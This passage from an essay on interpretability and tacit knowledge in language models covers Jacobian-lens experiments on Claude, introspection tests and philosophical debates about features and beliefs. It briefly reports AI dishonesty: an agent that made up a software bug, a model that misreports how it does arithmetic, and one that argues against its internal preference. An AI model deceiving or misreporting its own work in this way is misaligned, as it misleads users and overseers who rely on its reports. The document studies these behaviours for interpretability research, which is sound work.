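When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it is a good explanation of why the answer is 95, but the model had used a different one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but learned to do them by whatever means improved its predictions.

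The model resembles Polanyi's cyclist, who can ride even with an entirely wrong idea of how he keeps his balance. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026) compare the model's case with choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has switched the item they chose. They may then justify a choice they never made.

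The calculation is partly explicit, because later stages use the representations "near 92" and "ends in 5". The last-digit feature was also active when the model worked out the year in which a journal volume appeared, so it may be a common cause of the kind Davies's test requires. The model failed to state the procedure it used. But this evidence comes from one tracing method applied to a substitute network, and a wrong answer about how the model does arithmetic doesn't show how much else it could report correctly.

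### A lens for words the model could say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the representations that a model can put into words, then tested what else the model uses them for. They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each token it keeps a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, and the final version of the list determines the next token. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a tiny change to the list at an intermediate layer would change its final version, both at the same token and at later ones. A table of such rates of change is a Jacobian, so they named their method the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer ℓ they calculated

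J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where h_ℓ,t is the list at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the list at the final layer and token t′, which is either t or a later token. The average covers many tokens in 1,000 sample texts. To read an activation h, the researchers compute

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

J_ℓ converts the activation into the format of the final layer, and "norm" rescales it. W_U, the network's own last step, gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that sum to 1. The result is a ranked list of words.

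The averaging matters because a pattern may lead to a word in one text for reasons peculiar to that text. Suppose that strengthening some pattern slightly raises the scores of two words by these amounts:

| Word | Text about legs | Text about webs | Text about silk | Text about fear | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spider | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| eight | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

A lens made from the first text alone would map the pattern to "eight", while the lens averaged over all four texts maps it to "spider". More texts would widen the gap.

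Each token in the vocabulary thus has its own direction in the activations at each layer. The *J-space* consists of the activations that one can build by adding together a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. Without that limit, the J-space would probably include every possible activation, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the activations have dimensions.

In roughly the first third of the network, the lens yields mostly noise, and in the last few layers it shows the next token. In the layers between, it often shows words that appear in neither the input nor the output. When Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and, some layers later, "seven".

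### How much the J-space holds

About 25 of these directions are usually active at once, and they never account for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. The great majority of what the network computes is therefore outside the J-space.

The number 25 counts tokens rather than ideas. After the model had read only the word "shark" in a list of animals, the lens also showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". With lists of 80 words from one category, nearly the whole category appeared by the time the model had read the first few words, including words it had not reached yet. With lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words already read appeared at any point in the list, and only one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache had suspected that 25 was inflated because several tokens may describe different aspects of one object or scene. They think the J-space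 holds only a small number of coherent ideas, which would bring its capacity closer to that of human working memory, usually put at three or four items.

### What the model uses it for

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether these patterns affect the output by swapping one for another. They asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the lens showed "soccer". When they swapped the "soccer" direction for the "rugby" direction and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered "rugby".

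They also split the model's full pattern for a concept into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the pattern's variance. Swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5 per cent. The researchers had chosen the J-space directions for their tendency to produce words, so this result is less surprising than it looks.

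The same directions also carry steps the model never mentions, which is more surprising. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" before it answers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer to 6. Across 90 such two-step questions, swapping the J-space part of the unspoken step changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the change from spreading back into the J-space.

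Swaps of the unspoken step, "spider", worked best in earlier layers than those where swaps of the answer, "8", worked best. This suggests that the network uses the step before it has computed the answer. It is also evidence against the possible objection that the pattern for "spider" already contains a little of the pattern for "8", so that swapping it changes the answer directly.

One edit can also change several kinds of answer. With "China" in place of "France", the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. This resembles the test in which Davies's speaker learns that "a" stands for Jim and corrects ten sentences with one change. But only 76 of 192 swaps involving countries, animals, months and number words produced the right new answer, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the edit. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for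 number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

### A Spanish passage

The clearest evidence that the model uses more than it can state comes from different tasks that use the same information. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model Spanish passages that never mentioned the language, followed them with different questions, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space.

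| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer with the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language, after the researchers inserted a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

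Across eight passages, when the model had to name the language or reason from it, its answers almost always changed to match the swap, but its continuations hardly changed. So a model could report that a passage was in French while continuing it in good Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this to how people speak grammatically without thinking about grammar.

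The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, including tasks where swapping it made no difference. Its appearance therefore doesn't show that the network is using it for the task. The experiment is also limited because the researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question. The model could still use everything it had computed while reading the passage, perhaps including "Spanish" in the J-space there.

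A second experiment closes this gap, because it applied the swap to every token. The model had to continue text whose lines broke at a regular width, which required keeping track of how many characters each line contained. It did this well, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and a swap that would have turned any count in the forties into one in the sixties had no effect on the line breaks.

When the researchers instead asked how long the line was, number words appeared at 20 places in the text and the model answered 46. The same edit now changed the answer to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the edit changed the answer from F to S, although the model never had to output the number. The results were similar across 11 passages.

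If the network has an internal count that it uses to decide where to break the line, the count is an explicit representation, whether or not the J-space contains it. It is therefore not tacit knowledge, though it is easy to mistake for it. The model can state the count when a question calls for it. In the addition case, however, the model gave a false account of its method when asked. A system can thus fail to state something because nothing in it expresses the content, or because its speech doesn't draw on the part that does.

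### Life without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed most of the J-space's contents by deleting the ten strongest directions at each token, across a range of layers. They left in place the directions for words the model was likely to output next. They then gave the model 14 tasks.

Even the heaviest removal had almost no effect on how well the model answered multiple-choice exam questions, picked the odd one out, found an answer in a passage, or judged whether a text was positive or negative and whether a sentence was grammatical. Its performance on two-step questions dropped to near zero. The model also did worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with its J-space intact, at analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets, trivia questions and decoding a simple cipher. It did much better on math word problems when it could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate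 results were then in the text.

Anthropic describes the abilities that survive without the J-space as including the recall of simple facts, and those that fail as higher-order thinking. The trivia questions don't fit this division well. They mostly ask for facts, but the model had trouble producing answers, even though it could choose a correct one from a list. Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that don't need the J-space "automatic", and acknowledge that one could treat this as the word's definition. In that case, calling a task automatic doesn't explain why it survives, and they have no way to predict whether a new task will need the J-space.

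The J-space also helps the model withhold an answer. Dehaene and Naccache describe a test in which the model read about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name either the country they implied or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space barely affected the model's ability to name France when it was supposed to, but made it about five times as likely to name France when it was supposed to avoid it. People who could not use inner speech had a similar problem in the experiment described earlier, when they had to avoid reproducing a sequence they had learned.

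### An approximate tool

The lens can only show concepts that a single token can name. "Prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and a person has to notice that they belong together. Some readouts make no sense to anyone. The lens also doesn't show how words relate. A list with "John", "loves" and "girl" could stand for John loving the girl or the girl loving John. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a representation had to capture this difference. The J-space may contain such structure in a form the lens misses.

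The definition starts from words, so the method couldn't find a workspace that contained something else. People can reason with an image or a planned movement they would struggle to describe. A model that outputs only text may not need these, but the lens can't show that the model lacks them.

Anthropic invited three sets of experts to respond to the paper and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One reply came from Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, from which the paper takes its title. On this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and information becomes available to all of them when it enters a shared workspace. Dehaene and Naccache find the parallel with the J-space striking, but note that the brain sustains its workspace with loops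 of activity that a language model lacks while it computes a single token.

Butlin and colleagues, philosophers and cognitive scientists who study AI systems, accept that some of the model's representations are available both for report and for flexible reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a single system. The lens selects patterns with large effects on the output, so we would expect those patterns to have wide influence even if each worked through separate machinery. They would be more convinced by components that handle the whole J-space in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues found that a small set of attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, copies J-space patterns unusually faithfully. However, the measurements were averages and may reflect only fragments of the space.

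Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the paper leaves no doubt that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, though he expects the lens to miss things and produce false positives. His team repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a much smaller open model. Swapping concepts only weakly affected what the model reported. The tests across languages worked, but the rhyme and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because the model was weaker. In the two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the unspoken step, so the sceptic's explanation remains possible for that model.

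The lens's output depends heavily on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". Nanda's team also found that these tokens appeared when the model read ambiguous text, such as a line that might be from a poem or a story. An English vocabulary that splits the phrase into several tokens would have hidden this pattern. Commentators disagree about whether any of these results bear on consciousness, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position.

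### Noticing an injected thought

A model could report the contents of its J-space without being able to tell where they came from. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested this by adding the pattern for a concept to a model's activations, telling the model that he might have done so, and asking whether it noticed anything. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. It almost never claimed to notice one when he had added nothing.

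*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) reports the same 20 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model. But the ability collapsed when the researchers changed the question slightly, such as by asking the model to pick the concept from a list. The model was better at judging the strength of the added pattern, choosing correctly among four levels up to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It seems to have had some information about the pattern without reliable access to the concept the pattern represented.

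Gurnee and colleagues got higher rates by adding J-space directions while the model was still reading the question. The model named the added concept in most trials. For example, when they added "lightning", it reported a thought about lightning. Disabling the 1 per cent of attention heads that best relay the J-space cut the rate from 54 to 9 per cent, but disabling the same number of other heads did not reduce it.

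However, naming a thought is easier than noticing that someone has planted it. When the researchers planted no thought but began the model's reply with a claim to have detected one, the most likely next word was "elephant". The lens showed that "elephant" had already been in the J-space while the model read the question. The report therefore named a word that was present but wrongly implied that someone had planted it.

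Some of these contents also don't appear in the model's text. Researchers established which of two outcomes the model preferred, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, then started its reply with the other one. The word "BUT" appeared prominently in the lens, yet in 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for the outcome it had not preferred, with no sign of the objection in its text.

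### Can training make the rest statable?

If models explain themselves poorly because they learned from people how to explain, training them on better examples might help. Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) used existing interpretability methods to produce such examples in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained models to describe what a feature encodes, predict how intervening on the activations would change the output, and identify which parts of the input had influenced an answer. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer new questions of these kinds reasonably well.

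They also found that a model was generally better at explaining its own computations than another model was, even when the other model was more capable. This suggests that the trained model draws on something internal and hasn't just learned what sorts of explanation are usually right. But if the interpretability method used to produce the training examples misdescribes a computation, the model learns to repeat the mistake.

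Other researchers give a model's activations to a second model and have it describe them in ordinary language. Millicent Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether such descriptions reveal anything about the first model. On the usual benchmarks, the second model could do well using only the input text, without the activations. In controlled experiments where the two models had learned different things, the descriptions often reflected what the second model had learned. For example, if the first model has learned that an invented man called Henrik loves sushi, a second model that has not learned this might describe the activations as being about a man who loves herring, because of his name.

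The paper shows that a plausible description needs a control, though not that every such description is worthless. The Jacobian lens is less prone to this problem because it has no second model to supply the missing facts. But it produces only a list of words, which is much less informative than the sentences the other methods produce.

Training a model to explain itself may also change what it is explaining. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through 10,000 tasks and trained it to answer a question such as what the most honest next step would be. They never trained it on how to continue the tasks. They then tested it without interruptions, on transcripts in which an AI agent had earlier made up a software bug. Its dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" had become more common in its J-space, and deleting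 the directions for 176 related words raised the score to 0.22.

That result is welcome for making models more honest, but it complicates self-explanation. Training a version of Haiku to describe its two paths for addition might change how it adds, or the model might learn to repeat the description regardless of how it adds. Researchers could check by disabling the last-digit path in some sums and leaving it intact in others. If the model's explanations mentioned last digits only when that path was working, they would be tracking the computation. If they mentioned last digits every time, the model would have replaced a memorized schoolbook explanation with a more accurate one that was also memorized.

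## How tacit knowledge changes the reading of neural networks

The Jacobian lens and other methods that look for words a model could say can find only what the model represents as a separate item. Many researchers who try to explain neural networks have assumed that such items cover nearly everything a network knows, because they think it computes with features that a person could name. If some of a network's knowledge is tacit, even a complete list of its features would leave that knowledge out.

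### The strong feature hypothesis

The assumption spread with the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. The philosopher David Chalmers describes the best-known case in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In 2024, Anthropic researchers applied the method to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest set had 34 million directions, with around 100 active at a time. One was active for text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model bring up the bridge constantly. But just under half of the directions seemed interpretable, and only about half of London's boroughs had their own direction. Researchers could reasonably expect a larger set to fill the gaps.

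In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished the weak claim that networks represent some or many features as directions in their activations from the strong claim that they represent all or nearly all features this way. The strong feature hypothesis adds to the strong claim that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand on its own. If the hypothesis were true, a large enough catalogue of directions would describe the whole computation, and people could check that a network was safe by going through the catalogue. Smith doubted that many researchers would defend the hypothesis outright, but thought that much of their work relied on it.

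He accepted the weak claim but objected to the strong one because a catalogue can grow without explaining more. If a network represents coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features, an autoencoder with too many directions may list the nine combinations and miss the six features. Some useful items, such as a variable that counts a program's passes through a loop, also mean nothing outside the procedure they belong to.

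His main objection came from Dennett's essay on styles of representation. Someone choosing a chess move may have an internal representation of the board, but this only moves the problem from the real board to the internal one. If applying each rule meant looking up a further rule, the player could never make a move. At some point there must be machinery that moves knights correctly without looking up a rule, and nothing in it has to express how knights move. A system can also lack a separate representation of its reasons. Suppose AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, prefers one move to another after searching 200 moves ahead. Something in the program records the choice, but perhaps nothing smaller than the whole search expresses the reason for it.

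One reader replied that existing techniques could not tell a network with tacit knowledge from one whose features people fail to interpret. Smith answered that a structure that clearly did a job but could not be described in terms of directions would count against the hypothesis, and cited evidence that one-dimensional features do not cover everything. Another reader argued for expecting directions because, when a network has to decide between options, one direction runs perpendicular to the boundary between them. This is a good argument about the points where a network makes decisions, but it doesn't extend to everything that leads up to them.

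In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have said the hypothesis was wrong, rather than that it "could be" wrong. He also thought that far fewer researchers now held it, though this is one participant's impression. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, one still has to explain how the feature understands the concept. Like Lewis Carroll's story about inference, this regress shows that something must be tacit, but not how much. A network could explicitly represent every fact and goal that anyone cares about and leave only its basic operations tacit.

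### A rule without a feature

A small invented network shows how a rule that people do care about could be tacit. Suppose a chess network counts each side's pieces in the usual points (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook) and scores a position by its share of all the points on the board. If it has 20 points and its opponent has 17, its share is 20/37. It plays whichever move leads to the highest share.

| Own points and opponent's | Share now | Share after swapping rooks |
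|---|---|---|
| 20 and 17 | 0.541 | 0.556 |
| 17 and 17 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 17 and 20 | 0.459 | 0.444 |

The network swaps pieces when it is ahead and avoids swaps when it is behind, which is standard advice to chess players. It explicitly represents each side's point total and its own share of the points, but not the advice. It follows the advice because it computes the share by division, and an even swap raises the share of whichever side is ahead. A network that subtracted one total from the other would represent the same totals but would neither favor nor avoid even swaps, because an even swap leaves a 3-point lead at 3 points.

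A researcher who catalogued this network's features would find the totals and the share, but no feature for "swap when ahead". The network has that tendency even though no item in it represents the rule, just as Dennett's chess program tends to bring its queen out early without containing a rule to do so. So failing to find a feature for a rule doesn't show that the network lacks the rule.

A system can also pursue a goal without representing it anywhere. Smith's example is a bacterium, which spreads its genes effectively through many separate behaviours. A feature for deception would still be well worth finding, since it could reveal a danger, but a search that found no such feature would not show that the network was honest.

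A feature's label can also overstate what the model represents. Chalmers discusses a direction that was active when Claude was being sycophantic. A person can flatter others without having the concept of flattery, so the direction may mark a trait of the model rather than something the model represents about itself.

Some tacit knowledge may not survive being made explicit. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) distinguish tacit content that a new question can bring out from tacit content that is destroyed by being stated. Their example is a computer memory they designed, in which stored records sometimes collide. Repairing every collision lets a user retrace each path exactly, but it removes a confidence score that ranked direct paths above roundabout ones. They compare this to Polanyi's pianist, who seizes up when he attends to his fingers. It is unclear whether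 anything similar happens in neural networks. A researcher can study a copy of a network's weights without changing the original.

### Listing what a system believes and wants

Chalmers wants interpretability to identify more than the concepts active in a network. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network might be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Knowing the whole proposition is still not enough, because it could be a goal, a belief or something the system is merely supposing. Philosophers call these states *propositional attitudes*.

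Chalmers's central challenge is *thought logging*. A thought logger would take a network's weights and activations, and any relevant facts about its surroundings, and output a running list of the network's attitudes. In his simplest example, the log of a chess program contains the goal of winning, the judgement (held with 80 per cent confidence) that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move. No log could be complete, since a system that believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*. Chalmers suggests listing only the active or most important attitudes, and expects the project to take decades.

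In early 2025 he found that every existing method fell short:

- Probes need a researcher to choose the propositions beforehand and to know which are true. Jiahai Feng and colleagues partly avoided this by training one probe for names, one for countries and one for which name goes with which country, and so could read off that Greg lives in Italy. They did this only in small artificial worlds.
- Sparse autoencoders produce an open-ended list, but mostly of concepts. The Jacobian lens has the same limitation.
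- A model's written reasoning already consists of sentences and may mention goals, but it often misreports the model's internal processes and leaves things out.

A thought log does not require a system to store sentences internally. Chalmers notes that theories of mental content usually appeal to the information a state carries or to how the system uses that state. On one version of the use-based view, a system desires an outcome roughly if it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. A log based on this definition could include tacit goals.

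But two interpretations can fit the same system equally well, as with Biehl and Virgo's dial. One log might list the goal of swapping pieces when ahead, and another the goal of increasing a share of the points. Chalmers also suggests *mechanism logging*, which would record what inside the system is responsible for each entry. This seems essential for a tacit goal, because a reader could then tell whether an entry names something in the network or summarizes what the network tends to do.

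### Do distributed networks have separate beliefs?

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon had argued around 1990 that in some networks there would be no separate beliefs to list. As Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, explains, they began from the way people ordinarily explain one another. Alice goes to her office because she wants to send e-mail. She also wants to speak to her research assistant, but that isn't why she went. Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten that he unplugged the phone, and he may have forgotten nothing else. Such explanations treat beliefs and desires as separate states, each able to cause things by itself. The argument then runs:

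1. In a distributed network, no identifiable part represents any one proposition.
2. So the representation of a particular proposition does not cause anything the network does.
3. Ordinary psychology requires particular beliefs to cause particular actions.
4. So if the best models of the human mind are networks of this kind, ordinary psychology is false and there are no beliefs.

Egan denies that step 2 follows from step 1, because a cause need not be a separate part at every level of description. For example, geneticists say that a gene causes sickle cell anaemia, although the complex of chemicals that makes up the gene may have no distinct role in biochemistry. She adds that ordinary psychology makes no claim about how the brain realises beliefs. Six-year-olds are good at working out what other people believe and want, without any view of how the brain realises those states. Egan thinks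 ordinary psychology would be false only in bizarre cases, such as a population of robots that Martians controlled remotely.

Step 1 is also doubtful, because contents can share all their units and still be separable. Suppose a network of two units represents one content with the pattern (1, 1) and another with (1, −1). An activation of (5, 1) contains the first at strength 3 and the second at strength 2, since 3 × (1, 1) + 2 × (1, −1) = (5, 1). Subtracting 2 × (1, −1) removes the second content and leaves the first unchanged at (3, 3). Researchers did something similar when they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in Claude's J-space. Such swaps often fail, so step 1 may be true of some contents in a network and false of others.

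Egan's reply defends the claim that distributed networks have beliefs, but it doesn't identify which beliefs a given network has. She concedes that it may not be obvious how to add or remove a particular belief in a distributed network. If a belief corresponds to no separable part, a researcher can't find it by examining the parts and has to infer it from what the network does under many conditions.

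### Are the valuable capabilities the unexplainable ones?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes a much stronger claim about language models (LLMs), with an argument by contradiction:

1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model.
2. Then some set of human-readable rules would describe its behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set would be equivalent to an *expert system*, a program made of if-then rules.
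4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules cannot cover everything the model can do.
6. This contradicts the supposition.

Cheng concludes that a model's valuable capabilities are exactly those that rules cannot capture.

The argument fails at step 4. Step 3 requires "expert system" to mean any readable set of rules, whatever its length or author. But the evidence for step 4 comes from programs that engineers built, mainly in the 1980s, by interviewing specialists and writing down what they said. Those programs fell short partly because experts know more than they can tell, as Polanyi would have predicted. Their shortcomings are not evidence about rules obtained in other ways.

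For any language model that always picks its most likely next token, there is a set of if-then rules that gives the same outputs, with one rule for every possible input. Anyone could read a single rule, but nobody could write them all down, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, inputs of ten tokens alone would need 10⁵⁰ rules.

Cheng may mean a set of rules short enough for a person to take in. Step 4 is then plausible, but the history of expert systems still doesn't prove it. Cheng cites a better argument, a theorem from *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs. But an explanation can be wrong about some inputs and still be right about the ones that matter, so the theorem doesn't show that the valuable part and the unexplainable part are the same. For example, Claude's ability to add 36 and 59 is useful,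 and researchers explained the two paths it uses quite well.

Cheng also argues that rules should fail because people think in separate concepts, and so cannot capture variables that all continuously affect one another, no matter how many rules they write. For example, in an old Chinese story, Cook Ding carves an ox perfectly. His best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on his earlier wrist angle. But the arms of Watt's governor and the speed of its engine also continuously affect each other, and two equations describe them. Billions of interacting variables are far harder to describe than two, but that doesn't show that describing them is impossible in principle, as Cheng's argument requires.

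Cheng also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a model could not explain itself. Gödel proved that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove every truth it can express. This doesn't stop a system from describing itself, and programmers have long written programs that print their own code.

### Teaching people what a network knows

People can learn some of a network's knowledge without anyone stating it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess knowledge that AlphaZero had and people lacked. AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself. The researchers searched its activations for directions that could explain its plans, preferring those that involved the fewest units. They kept a direction only if it carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and if another program could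 learn the concept it represented and use it to solve a task.

The researchers then turned the surviving concepts into puzzles for four top grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 and starts regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board. After studying examples of AlphaZero's choices, the grandmasters got better at finding such moves, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans. Four people is a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with the puzzles.

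This is good evidence against the idea that superhuman knowledge must be beyond human grasp. The evidence is less of a problem for Cheng, who thinks apprentices learn from a master in much the same way, by practice rather than rules. But Schut and colleagues also found a direction in the network for each concept, so this knowledge could be at least partly inspected. Because their method starts by looking for directions, it would miss any of AlphaZero's knowledge that is purely tacit.

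Schut and colleagues relied on the grandmasters' ability to generalise from examples, and noted that passing on machine concepts might otherwise require new language. In 2025 John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, who had also worked on the chess study, proposed coining words for concepts that people and machines do not share. To demonstrate this, they taught a language model new words that controlled the length or variety of its answers. Such a word lets people easily refer to a behaviour and call it up, but it doesn't show that the model already had an explicit concept, because a word can also trigger a tacit tendency.

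A full statement, however, may teach people very little. Chuma and colleagues describe a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, that was found with an AI model called Fable and announced in July 2026. A short calculation confirms it. But the mathematician Terence Tao said that it looked like a "massive miracle" when presented this way, and he wrote a longer account to digest it for himself. Unlike the grandmasters, who had learned to use ideas that nobody had put into words for them, Tao had a complete statement and still had to work out why it was true.

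### Testing for a tacit rule

Suppose a researcher suspects that the chess network described earlier follows the rule "swap pieces when ahead", but doesn't know how it scores positions. She could train a *probe* to detect the information the rule uses, which is whether the network is ahead, because the share is above 0.5 exactly when the network has more points. But she couldn't train a probe to detect the rule itself, because a probe is trained by comparing cases where something is present with cases where it is absent. The rule is built into the network's weights, so the network follows it in every position and there are no cases without it to compare.

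She could then try an *intervention*, changing the network's own total from 20 to 14 while its opponent has 17. The network's share becomes 14/31, or 0.452. Swapping rooks would lower it to 9/21, or 0.429, so the network should now refuse a swap it would have accepted before. A refusal would show that the total controls swapping in the way the rule predicts. However, a network with a separate habit for each kind of piece would behave identically if every habit used the same total.

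Selective damage, as in the test based on Evans's speaker, could distinguish these possibilities. If she disabled the division and left only a subtraction, the preference for even swaps should vanish for queens, rooks and knights together, while the network still made legal moves and took undefended pieces. If the swaps were separate habits, damage could remove rook swaps alone. But the division also produces other tendencies, such as giving pawns more weight late in the game, because winning a pawn raises the share from 0.5 to 0.513 when each side has 20 points and to 0.556 when each has 5. The damage would remove that tendency too, so although it would show that the swaps have a common cause, it would not show that this cause is specific to swapping.

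*Unfamiliar cases* can show that the researcher has worded the rule badly. Suppose the network leads by 20 points to 17 and can trade its queen, worth 9, for pieces worth 8. The trade is uneven, so the rule "make even swaps when ahead" does not cover it. But the network's share of the points rises from 20/37 (0.541) to 11/20 (0.55), and it makes the trade. A failure would be harder to interpret. If the network played badly in a position with three queens, it might be dividing correctly but have miscounted the points, much as the taxi network took wrong turns because it had lost track of the taxi.

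Finally, she could test *transfer to people* by showing players the network's choices and asking them to predict new ones. Success would show that people can learn the regularity from examples, whether or not they can state it. But the players might have learned only to make even swaps when ahead, in which case they would get the offer for the queen wrong. If they learned nothing, the examples may have been poor, and the network could still be following the rule. A player who worked out the formula could explain every swap to other people, though the network would still contain nothing that expresses the rule.
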